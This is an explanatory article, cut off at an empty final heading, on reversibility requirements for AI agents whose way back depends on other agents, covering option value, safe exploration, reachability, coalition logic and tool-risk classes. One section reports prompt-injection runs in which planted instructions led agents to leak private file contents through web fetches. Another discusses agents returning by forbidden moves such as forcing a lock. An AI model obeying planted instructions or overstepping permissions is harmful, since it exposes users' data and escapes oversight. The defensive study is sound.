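# Reversibility requirements when the way back depends on other agents cooperating

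## Keeping a way back as a safety requirement

A reversibility requirement is a rule that tells an agent to avoid actions it cannot take back. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a trading program. Researchers in AI safety usually state the rule in terms of a *home state*, which is the situation, or set of acceptable situations, to which the agent must be able to return. A rover, for example, may drive down into a crater only if it can climb out. Most of the technical work imagines the agent alone in its surroundings, so that its return depends on slopes, motors and luck. But the way back often depends on someone else, such as a shop that has to refund a payment or another driver who has to brake. These cases are harder, and most of the definitions people apply to them come from the case of an agent acting alone.

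### What an undo is worth

Designers want a rule that keeps mistakes reversible because they do not fully trust the objectives they write. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase standing on the shortest path. If nobody thought to include the vase in the objective, the agent breaks it. Listing every such harm in advance takes a great deal of effort and probably won't work in complicated settings. Even simple prohibitions have exceptions. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) notes that a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping. A reversibility rule demands less foresight because the designer can watch what happens, discover what she left out and correct it.

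Economists worked out what this is worth in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied irreversible decisions whose future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a tract of wild land and two periods. If the owner develops in the first period, the land stays developed in the second. If she holds off, she learns at the start of the second period what each use is worth, and then chooses. The advantage of choosing after learning is

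E[max(value kept, value developed)] − max(E[value kept], E[value developed]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This is never negative, since someone who chooses after seeing the facts can always copy the choice she would have made blind. Nor does it require any aversion to risk. An owner who cares only about averages should still pay something to keep the choice open, provided the news could change her mind.

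The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. Preserving it for good yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while preserving it now and farming the land later yields 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, preserving for good is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it doesn't. A simple comparison between preserving for good and farming at once for a certain 210 would favour farming, even though waiting is worth more.

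The value of keeping a way back depends on having a chance to learn. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance will never be resolved. Similarly, an undo button is of little use to a designer who never checks what her machine did.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Whether it also covers choices of degree was disputed. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it mostly does and that the real exceptions are rather special. Even on their reading, the argument supports giving up some benefit to keep options open, which is weaker than a ban on irreversible acts. Krakovna and colleagues argue against absolute constraints with the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. An agent that may never make its starting state unreachable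 will refuse to make the omelette, however large the reward.

Fisher's model also assumes that an owner who holds off in the first period can pick either use in the second without anyone else's agreement.

### An agent alone with its environment

Researchers use a few terms to turn the rule into something a machine can follow. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. A *transition probability* is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Each step may bring a reward, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as the same reward now. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up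 a *Markov decision process*, and the agent supplies the policy separately. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without a good policy and finds one by trial and error, but some errors prevent it from continuing.

Most efficiency proofs for early exploration algorithms assumed that the agent could get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an ergodic world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and objects that physical systems break. A crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own.

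Their replacement requires a return policy that, if someone recalls the agent at a random moment, brings it home with probability at least δ, a safety level that the user sets. This probability accounts for all the places where the agent might be and all the ways the world might work, given what the agent knows. The same return policy has to serve for every version of the world the agent thinks possible. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate the reason with an agent that knows one of two moves leads back but not which. Setting out is reckless for this agent, even though every possible world contains a return route.

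Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general, so no one expects an algorithm to solve every large case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check. They tested it on simulated Martian terrain, with a rover that could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. With δ at 0.98, the rover removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the map as a rover with no safety rule, which soon got stuck in a crater. A less strict δ of 0.70 let the rover learn nearly five times as much as it did at 0.98. A follow-up, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), obtained similar guarantees with less computation by starting from states known to be safe and working outwards.

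These methods needed a small world and an explicit model of it. Eysenbach and colleagues instead had the agent learn how to return. One policy attempts the task and a second, the reset policy, practises returning to the start. Before each move, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could return afterwards, which in the simplest version is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent drops the move and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of outside rescues by 78 per cent without making learning take longer.

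Eysenbach and colleagues call these rescues hard resets, and on a real robot a hard reset usually means that a person picks the robot up. The states and actions don't include this person. The algorithm treats her help as a function call that always succeeds but carries a penalty, so even an agent modeled as acting alone depends on someone else. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) makes this dependence more explicit. Its method trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is irreversible, since that is when a robot needs help.

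### Learning what can be undone

A classifier of this kind needs labelled examples, and labels for reversibility are scarce. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used the order of events instead. They trained a network to put shuffled snapshots in order and treated high confidence as a sign of irreversibility. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. Snapshots of a dropped glass are easy to order because the glass is always whole before it is broken, but a ball goes down and comes back up, so two snapshots of it don't show which came first. The method can either penalize the agent for irreversible moves or use a filter to reject them. The penalty suited Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because about half the levels require at least one irreversible push.

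The method learns from what usually happened. If everyone in the records who left a building later walked back in, leaving will look reversible, regardless of why someone let them in.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) had an agent count its returns to keep a running estimate, for each state and action, of the chance of getting back within a fixed number of steps. The agent is penalized when that chance is low. The program also puts the agent back where it was when a move turns out much worse than expected. In a standard grid task with a cliff, falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. In their ablation, however, nearly all of the improvement came from this rollback. Rollback alone scored slightly better than the full system, and the reversibility penalty alone scored worse than ordinary learning with neither. The simulator performs the rollback by overwriting one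 variable, which a robot on a real cliff cannot do.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests how well these ideas work when the world really is irreversible, using simulated tasks with an adjustable setting. In the simplest task, a moving point has to get past a sink that pulls harder than the point can push, and the setting widens the sink while leaving a route to the goal. As the sink widened, learned reset policies, standard safe-learning methods and the 2025 rollback method all ended up in it more often. When the sink was the same size but had a weaker pull, none of the reset-free methods stayed in it. One planner with a learned model of the world eventually found a fast route across, but it often fell in while exploring.

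An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of irreversible error at every step has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps without one, and that chance approaches zero if it keeps running at the same risk. Shaik and Venkataraman also point out that the order-of-events approach fails once an object has come to rest on the floor, out of reach, because each snapshot is then identical to the next and there is no order to detect.

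Their own remedy is a filter that takes control when the estimated chance of return falls below a threshold. It cut the share of runs that ended in a small sink from 63 per cent to zero, but for a much larger sink the share fell only from 89 to 88 per cent. On a simulated robot arm with a cube sliding towards the edge of a table, the filter predicted falls almost perfectly but could not prevent them, because the arm could not reach round in front of the cube. The only option left was to call a human, so even in the best current work on agents that are supposedly alone, the way back can depend on someone else's help.

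### Reachability and the gate

"Can it get back?" is too coarse a question for most purposes, since a return tomorrow and a return in ten years both count as yes. Krakovna and colleagues use a graded measure, as an ingredient in penalties for side effects. *Reachability* is how surely and how soon an agent can get from one state to another under its best available policy. Write g for the discount factor and N for the number of steps the trip takes. The reachability of state y from state x is

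R(x; y) = max over policies of E[g^N],

the best expected value of the discount factor raised to the number of steps needed. A trip that never arrives contributes zero. If g equals 1, delay costs nothing and the measure reduces to the probability of ever arriving.

Now take a traveller who can leave home alone but can re-enter only when a gatekeeper opens the gate. Outside, the traveller knocks once per step, and the gatekeeper opens with probability p each time. After one knock the traveller is either home, where reachability is 1, or still outside, where it is whatever it was before. Hence

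R = g[p + (1 − p)R], which gives R = gp / (1 − g(1 − p)).

With a discount factor of g = 0.95, discounted reachability R is about 0.905 if the gatekeeper opens on half of all attempts and about 0.487 if it opens on one in twenty. The second score is about the same as for a guaranteed return in fourteen steps, although the average wait is twenty. Undiscounted reachability is 1 for any gatekeeper whose probability of opening, p, is above zero, even if p is one in a million, so a designer who checks only whether return is possible will not notice the difference.

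Averaging over uncertainty about the gatekeeper can also make the way back look safer than it is. Suppose he is equally likely to be a man who always opens the gate or one who never does. Averaging the two gives a gatekeeper who opens half the time, and so a reachability of 0.905, or 1 without discounting. The correct figures are 0.475 and 0.5, because in half of the possible worlds the traveller never gets through. Moldovan and Abbeel warned against this kind of averaging, with an example in which an unsafe policy looks safe under the mean transition probabilities. On their Martian terrain, a rover that used the averaged model did as badly as one with no safety rule. Their method evaluates the possible worlds separately, so it would give the correct figures for the gate.

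It would still treat each possible gatekeeper as a fixed probability. The maximum in the definition runs over the traveller's policies, and nothing in the formula represents the gatekeeper's choices. Suppose he has opened to half of all knocks for years. Then he realises that the traveller has nowhere else to sleep and starts charging for entry, or he hears what the traveller did in town and stops opening at all. The 0.905 summarised his old conduct fairly but doesn't predict how he will act now. A modeller can patch some of this by adding the gatekeeper's mood to the state, but only if she knows the rule by which the mood changes and he doesn't revise that rule for reasons she hasn't modelled.

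Learning algorithms have the same problem. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that when each learner treats the others as part of its environment, that environment keeps changing. A more accurate description is a *Markov game*, in which the next state depends on what every agent does. The probability that a knock succeeds then depends on what the gatekeeper does.

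## Who can bring about the return

Whether the traveller gets home depends on the gatekeeper's choices, so a definition of reversibility has to include those choices. Planning theory, the branch of AI that works out courses of action in advance, offers a starting point. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) and others studied actions with one certain outcome, where undoing an action means finding a sequence of further actions that leads back. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to actions with several possible outcomes and no stated probabilities, such as knocking on the gate.

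### Grades of undoing

An action with several possible outcomes is *weakly reversible* if the agent has a policy under which, from every outcome, at least one course of events leads back to the original state. The agent may still need luck to return. For a guarantee, Med and colleagues require that an agent following the policy stop only in the original state and never enter a state from which the policy can no longer lead back.

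Their example is airing a room. The agent opens a door and a window, and later wants both shut. Closing the window may break it, and no action in the model repairs glass, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window breaks only in a draught, the agent can shut the door first and then the window, and will eventually get both shut. The door doesn't always close, though, so the agent may have to try several times, with no limit on how many.

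Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, treat reversals without that limit as a separate kind. In a *finite strong* reversal, the policy has no loops, so the agent is back within a fixed number of steps whatever happens. A *strong-cyclic* reversal also succeeds eventually, but every policy that achieves it contains a loop, which the agent may have to repeat any number of times. Med and colleagues use "strong" for both. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that checking whether a return is guaranteed is at least as hard as checking whether one is possible.

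### Reversal within a budget

Canonaco and colleagues also assign a cost to every action and ask whether the agent can undo something within a budget k. They define a weak and a strong budget. For the weak budget, they find the lowest cost of a successful return from each outcome and take the largest of these costs. The strong budget is the highest cost of any course of events that the return policy allows.

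The running example is a shopping agent with an item in its cart. It places an order and then wants to get back to having the item in the cart. Sending back a shipped item costs 10, and every other action costs 1. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to send it back instead of cancelling, so the cost is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Covering the order therefore takes a budget of at least 12, even if everything goes well.

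In the worst case, the effort has no upper bound, because the item can become unavailable before the agent gets it into the cart, which sends the agent back to searching. Each repetition adds 2 to the effort, and there is no limit to how many the agent may need. Adding an item to the cart in the first place is much safer, since the agent can undo it with an effort of 1 whatever happens.

The unbounded cost depends on the choice of home state. If the user only wants no order outstanding, cancelling costs 1, returning a shipped item costs 10, and neither involves a loop. The example also ignores the possibility that the shop refuses a return. The agent sends the item back for 10, but in practice somebody has to accept the parcel and refund the money.

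Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, using a restricted search that can miss some return policies. They found weak reversals for 900 actions. Of these, 383 had a finite strong bound of at most two steps, and 506 had only a strong-cyclic guarantee. All but two of the 506 came from a single problem domain, so the proportions depend heavily on which problems are tested. The difference between the two guarantees still matters for deciding when an agent may act alone. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that the agent proceed when an action has a small finite strong bound, and consider asking a human first when the action has no finite strong bound.

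### Dice and gatekeepers

A strong-cyclic guarantee assumes *fairness*, which Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) define precisely in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*. Under their definition, if an agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action must also occur infinitely often. When the goal is simply to reach a target, a policy succeeds under this assumption exactly when it succeeds with probability one, provided every outcome has a fixed nonzero probability.

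That suits dice, where someone who needs a six can keep throwing. No number of throws guarantees a six, but the chance of fifty throws without one is about 1 in 9,000, so she has little to worry about.

Knocking on the gate can be treated in the same way, as an action with two outcomes, open and shut. The policy "knock until the gate opens, then walk in" is strong-cyclic, so leaving home counts as guaranteed to be reversible. But the guarantee holds only because the fairness assumption rules out a gatekeeper who decides never to open the gate again. Undiscounted reachability has the same defect.

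The traveller can't test the fairness assumption either. A thousand refusals in a row are consistent with it, because the gatekeeper might open on the next knock. Only an endless run of refusals would violate it, and no one can observe that. With a die, the traveller can base his belief in fairness on how dice work, without having to watch it forever. He may have reasons to trust a gatekeeper too, but they would have to be specific to this gatekeeper, such as his wages or his character.

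Planners don't have to assume that every action is fair. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) lets the modeller state which actions are fair and treat the rest as adversarial, meaning that the worst outcome may occur every time. If all actions are adversarial, the only solutions are plans that finish within a bounded number of steps. A model of the traveller's journey could treat the weather as fair and the gatekeeper's answer as adversarial. Leaving home would then no longer count as guaranteed to be reversible.

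This is the right answer for a traveller who wants to depend on nobody, but it is not much use to one who is prepared to depend on the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper is still only a source of outcomes in the model, so the model can't show that the two of them could get the traveller home if both tried.

### What a coalition can force

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic, usually called ATL, that can express which players can bring about an outcome. An ATL model lists the players, the possible states, the moves each player has in each state, and the state that follows from each combination of moves. It is much like a Markov game without probabilities or rewards.

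The central formula for a way back is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩F home.

C is a coalition, meaning any set of players, and F means "now or sometime in the future" (*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, 2023). The formula is true in a state if the members of C have strategies that lead to the home state whatever the other players do. A strategy specifies what a player does after any history of play.

Suppose the gate example has three states: the traveller is at home, outside with the gate shut, or outside with the gate open. At home, he can stay or leave, and if he leaves, the gate shuts behind him. The gatekeeper then chooses whether to open it. Once open, it stays open, and the traveller chooses whether to walk in. The table shows which coalitions can force a return from each state.

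| State | Traveller alone | Gatekeeper alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside, gate open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside, gate shut | No | No | Yes |

The top row is trivial, because F includes the present and the traveller is already home, so checking the formula there doesn't show that he can safely leave. A designer has to check it in the states the traveller might enter. If he may enter only states from which he can return alone, he never goes out, since the gate shuts behind him every time, but he can leave if he may rely on the gatekeeper.

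The gatekeeper alone fails for a less obvious reason. He can open the gate, but he can't make the traveller come in.

Alur and colleagues distinguish between "collaborative possibility", where all the players together could bring something about, and "adversarial possibility", where one player can do so against any opposition. Weak reversibility is collaborative, with chance counted as one of the cooperating players. If a component can force a result whatever its surroundings do, it can still force that result after a designer adds other components to the system, but a result that was only collaboratively possible may become impossible.

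### Working backwards from home

A computer can find every state from which a coalition can force a return. Alur and colleagues do this by starting at the destination:

1. Put the home state in a set. If several states would be acceptable, put all of them in.
2. Find every state outside the set in which the members of C have moves that lead into the set at the next step, whatever moves the other players make. Add these states.
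3. Repeat step 2 with the larger set, and stop when a round adds nothing.

In symbols, let W₀ be the set of home states, and let Pre(C, W) be the states from which C can force the next state to lie in W. Each round computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ Pre(C, Wᵢ).

The number of states is finite, so the process has to stop.

For the traveller alone, the set starts with "at home". The first round adds "outside, gate open", because he can walk in. The second adds nothing, because the gatekeeper can keep a shut gate shut. For the gatekeeper alone, even the first round adds nothing. If the gate is open, the traveller can stay outside, and if it is shut, opening it doesn't bring anyone home in one step. For both together, the first round adds "outside, gate open" and the second adds "outside, gate shut", because the gatekeeper can open the gate and so reach a state already in the set.

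The calculation also produces a plan. In each state, the members of C make the moves that caused the algorithm to add that state, without needing to remember earlier states. If they follow the plan, a state added in round i is at most i steps from home. A successful ATL check is therefore a strong guarantee that C can return in finitely many steps, whatever the agents outside C do. If every step uses one unit of a resource, the round number is also the number of units needed in the worst case.

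Fairness can be reintroduced as an assumption about particular players. Alur and colleagues give the example of a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a railway crossing. The controller can grant, delay, or deny the request, and a denial sends the train back to ask again. Without a fairness assumption, the train can't guarantee that it will get in. Under *strong fairness*, a controller that has infinitely many opportunities to grant a request must grant it infinitely often, so the train gets in by asking repeatedly.

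Under *weak fairness*, the controller has to grant a request only if the opportunity to do so stays open without interruption. He can deny every request and still meet this condition, because each denial closes the opportunity until the train asks again. A rule against keeping anyone waiting forever would have the same loophole at the traveller's gate, where the gatekeeper could promptly turn the traveller away each time he knocked.

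### Returning coalitions

A coalition C is a *returning coalition* from some state if ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F home is true there. It is *minimal* if it stops being one when any member leaves. Minimal coalitions are the useful ones to list, because a returning coalition can still force the return after others join. The new members can do whatever they might have done as outsiders. A return is *unilateral* when the traveller alone is a returning coalition.

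When the traveller is outside the shut gate, the only minimal returning coalition is the traveller and the gatekeeper. If the town has a second gate with its own keeper, there are two minimal coalitions, each made up of the traveller and one keeper. If instead the single gate has two locks, and a different keeper holds each key, the only minimal coalition is the traveller and both keepers. An additional keeper can therefore make the traveller safer or less safe, depending on whether he needs the cooperation of only one keeper or both.

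The list also shows who can strand the traveller. In models where players take turns, Alur and colleagues note that either a coalition can force the return or the remaining players can together prevent it. A group can therefore keep the traveller out exactly when it includes at least one member of every minimal coalition that can force his return. Both keepers have to refuse when there are two gates, but one refusal is enough when there are two locks.

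A returning coalition doesn't have to include the agent that needs to return. A person who picks up a stuck robot and carries it back to its starting place, as in the hard resets that Eysenbach and colleagues counted, is a returning coalition by herself. If the robot can drive away from her, she also needs its cooperation.

When players move at the same time, an ATL formula can be false even though a return is very likely, because the formula requires a guarantee. Suppose there are two doors, and every night a guard picks one to block while the traveller picks one to try. No plan guarantees that the traveller gets in, because the guard could happen to block the door he picks every night. The formula is therefore false for the traveller. But if he tosses a coin each night and the guard can't see the result, he has an even chance of getting in each night and eventually gets in with probability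 one.

### Help and non-interference

Suppose the traveller wedges the gate open before he goes into town. The gatekeeper could pull the wedge out while the traveller is away. If the gatekeeper leaves it alone, the traveller comes back and walks in.

In ATL, as with the shut gate, the only minimal coalition that can force a return is the traveller and the gatekeeper together. The traveller can't force it alone, because the gatekeeper might remove the wedge. Leaving the wedge alone counts as a move in ATL, just as opening a gate does. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that a formula treats everyone in the coalition as cooperating and everyone outside it as competing. ATL therefore has no category for a gatekeeper who is merely indifferent.

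Wedging the gate open before leaving is usually a much better fallback than knocking on return. The wedge works even if the gatekeeper is asleep, ill, busy or unaware that the traveller exists, while a knock fails in all these cases, even if he isn't hostile. A traveller who knocks also has to persuade the gatekeeper to open, whereas the wedge stays in place as long as nobody gives him a reason to remove it. But a request for help can at least produce an answer. If the gatekeeper takes the wedge out at noon, the traveller may not find out until he gets back that night.

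A modeller can tell whether the traveller needs the gatekeeper's help or only his non-interference by marking one of each player's moves as doing nothing. She then fixes the gatekeeper to that move and runs the backward algorithm for the traveller alone. The traveller gets home if the gate is wedged open, so he needs only non-interference in that case, but he needs help if the gate is shut. The result depends on which move the modeller marks as doing nothing. If the gatekeeper clears the gateway every evening as part of his job, leaving the wedge in place is a departure from his routine, and the traveller should count it as help.

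Worst-case reasoning can also be too pessimistic about people who have interests of their own. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) study when a coalition gains by breaking away from an arrangement. They object to requiring that it gain against every response from the others, including responses the others would never rationally choose, and propose counting only responses that leave those others no worse off than they were originally. Applied to the gate, this test could distinguish ignoring a knock from pulling out the wedge. If the gatekeeper dislikes getting out of his chair, ignoring a knock leaves him no worse off, so the traveller still has to worry about it. To pull out the wedge he would have to get up and walk, so the traveller could discount that, unless the gatekeeper would gain from a closed gate.

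### Information and permission

Sometimes the traveller has a move that would get him home but doesn't know which one it is. For example, the gate might have a keypad instead of a gatekeeper. The keypad locks for good after three wrong codes, and a neighbour knows the code but the traveller doesn't. Under basic ATL, the traveller can still return alone, because some sequence of key presses opens the gate and a strategy can depend on the full state of the world, including the code. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent was in the same position, since it knew that one of two moves led back but not which one.

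The remedy is to require a player to act the same way in any two situations he can't tell apart. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) uses a version of ATL in which a strategy has to succeed on every path that the coalition considers possible. In one of its examples, two agents who want to collide have no strategy that they can be sure will make them collide. With this requirement, the traveller at the keypad is no longer a returning coalition on his own. He needs the neighbour, and adding her to the coalition helps only if the model includes some way for her to tell him the code, so it doesn't help if her phone is off.

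The helper, too, can lack information. A gatekeeper who is willing to open the gate can't help if the bell is broken and he doesn't know anyone is outside. Checking such cases is harder, and Alur and colleagues show that with partial information no algorithm can settle every ATL question.

Permission raises a different problem, because the traveller may be able to return by a move he isn't allowed to make. If he owns a crowbar, he can force the gate, and ATL will count his return as unilateral. Whether it should count depends on why the designer wanted a way back. A lost hiker in a snowstorm should probably break in. A delivery robot that breaks any lock in its way can return reliably but will cause a great deal of trouble. To exclude such returns, the designer deletes the forbidden moves from the model unless someone has given permission. The person who can give it then belongs to the returning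 coalition, even though she never touches the gate.

The train controller in Alur and colleagues' model works this way. It can't withdraw a grant, so a train that holds one can enter whatever the controller does next. Most permissions are easier to revoke. If the gatekeeper gives the traveller a pass before the traveller leaves but can cancel it at any time, the pass is like the wedge. The traveller needs no further help but still depends on the gatekeeper not cancelling the pass.

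## What counts as having returned

Suppose the traveller comes back at three in the morning and knocks until the gatekeeper gets out of bed and opens the gate. The traveller is now home, and in the three-state model of the gate he is in the same state as before he left. But the gatekeeper is annoyed and from now on will answer one knock in twenty instead of one in two, so it will be much harder for the traveller to return from his next trip. The model doesn't capture this change because its states don't include the gatekeeper's opinion of him.

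### Four targets

The strictest standard for a return is restoring the exact earlier state. A state is supposed to include everything that affects what happens next, so it includes other agents' memories, which affect what they do. An agent that posts a message and deletes it a minute later has restored the page, but anyone who read the message still knows its contents. By this standard, a return is impossible once an agent whose behavior matters has noticed the change.

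Most people count an action as undone if the resulting state is acceptable. A customer who cancels a hotel room and loses a small fee is slightly worse off than before she booked, but she would usually say she had undone the booking. The cancellation is a *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect without exactly restoring the earlier state.

An agent might instead want its earlier range of options back. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) build a theory of language-model agents around this goal in *Revisable by Design*. They argue that an irreversible action permanently shrinks the set of outcomes an agent can still reach, and that a better planner can't enlarge it again. The hotel customer may have her money back and still be unable to book the same room at the same price. But an agent that has moved every file into a new folder has changed the state a great deal and probably lost no options.

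Finally, returning may also mean restoring the agent's earlier relations with others. Damage to these relations often leaves the agent with fewer options later, as it did with the annoyed gatekeeper. It can also matter for its own sake, since the gatekeeper lost a night's sleep whether or not the traveller ever goes out again.

People who disagree about whether something is reversible may have different targets in mind. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. A correction is nearly as good as an undo if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but close to useless if it contained a stranger's medical records.

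### Conditions for an exact return

Waghmare and Sufi are concerned with agents that act by calling tools, such as a function that edits a file or issues a refund. They require three things before they will call an action exactly restorable:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent, with the authority it already has, can write that state back without another person's intervention.
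- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Backups handle only the first of these. The other two concern other people, and together they require a return that needs no one else's cooperation and that nobody outside has had a chance to react to. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes that relax these requirements step by step.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
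|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval |

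A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. R3 includes any recovery that needs a human, so it covers many of the returns that depend on another agent. R2 is harder to place because some compensations, such as refunds, also depend on someone else.

The two researchers gave draft labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 333 of the tools in R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 in R1. These figures count the available tools and don't measure how often agents use them.

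Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed, and settled on a class for 148. His rating matched the registry's for 75, was harder to undo for 67, and was easier to undo for six. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry called restorable, and he agreed about only one of them. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might be watching and who could carry out the recovery. The review suggests that an R1 label alone isn't enough reason to let an agent act freely, but it can't show which set of labels is right, because Sufi is one of the authors and worked from AI suggestions.

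The protocol has its own flags for tools, such as read-only and destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these flags into their own classes, and the result differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The flags cannot indicate that a compensation exists, so the translation never produces R2.

A tool that only reads can still disclose information. When an agent fetches a web page, the site's operator sees the requested address, and an agent that has just read a private file could put the file's contents in that address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats such fetches as possible disclosures, using recorded runs in which an attacker had planted instructions. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have asked for approval before that action every time, compared with 18 times for a rule that asks only before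 writes. All of the improvement came from how the guard treats web fetches. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine requests to about 1,900.

### Erasing a colleague's work

Restoring a saved copy of an earlier state can erase work that other people have done since the agent saved it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and a recovery program restored the file to its state before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. The restored file matched the original exactly, so a check that only compared the two would have recorded a perfect recovery.

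They tried two more careful methods. One restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, so in this case it left the file alone and referred the problem to a person. The other, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

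The same thing happened with Git, which records a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. The standard command for undoing the latest commit works if the agent's commit is still the latest. If a contributor has added another commit since then, the command removes the contributor's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stays on disk. In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the row, and the database then looked as it had before the agent started. A guard that first checked for later changes prevented the loss in both programs.

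A few recoveries failed even though nobody else was involved. Undoing a commit made in the middle of a merge lost Git's record that a merge was under way, even though the draft registry had classed commits as restorable. Deleting a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind. These were small, artificial tests, and the later edits always came strictly after the agent's and before the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when a colleague saves her work between the check and the restoration.

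Users usually want the present state without the agent's change. That is easy to define when a colleague has worked on another paragraph. But if she has copied a wrong figure from the agent's edit into her own forecast, undoing the edit won't correct the forecast, and deleting the forecast would destroy her work. Someone has to decide what to do about the forecast, and it probably shouldn't be the agent.

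Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, let the user decide what counts as having returned. Their system, TaskVM, operates ordinary applications through the screen. The user lists what should change and what must stay as it is, and if a colleague edits a shared document in the meantime, the system shows the edit as a conflict for the user to settle. Yang and colleagues say they cannot roll back other companies' applications all at once, and that a checkpoint "is not time travel". TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that required this. Two simpler agents succeeded in none of their eight trials because they had no restore command.

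### Sagas

Database researchers ran into the problem of other people's work in the 1980s. A *transaction* is a group of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. While it runs, it holds on to the data it needs, so shorter transactions have to wait. A wait of a second is tolerable, but a wait of hours or days is not. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions and letting other users' transactions run between them. Either every step succeeds, or the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the job has done so far.

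Write T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ for the steps and C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ for their compensations. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁,

so it offsets the most recent completed step first. Suppose a trip needs a flight, a hotel and a train. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

A saga's drawback is that each step takes effect for everyone as soon as it finishes. For example, if a saga is holding a hotel's last room, the hotel turns away another guest. Cancelling frees the room, but by then that guest has gone elsewhere. The people who write a saga's compensations therefore decide in advance what end state would be acceptable, and the compensations are designed to reach it.

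A bank that runs a saga inside its own database also controls the compensating transactions, whereas an agent that books travel relies on the airline, hotel and railway to carry them out.

### Compensations that others must honour

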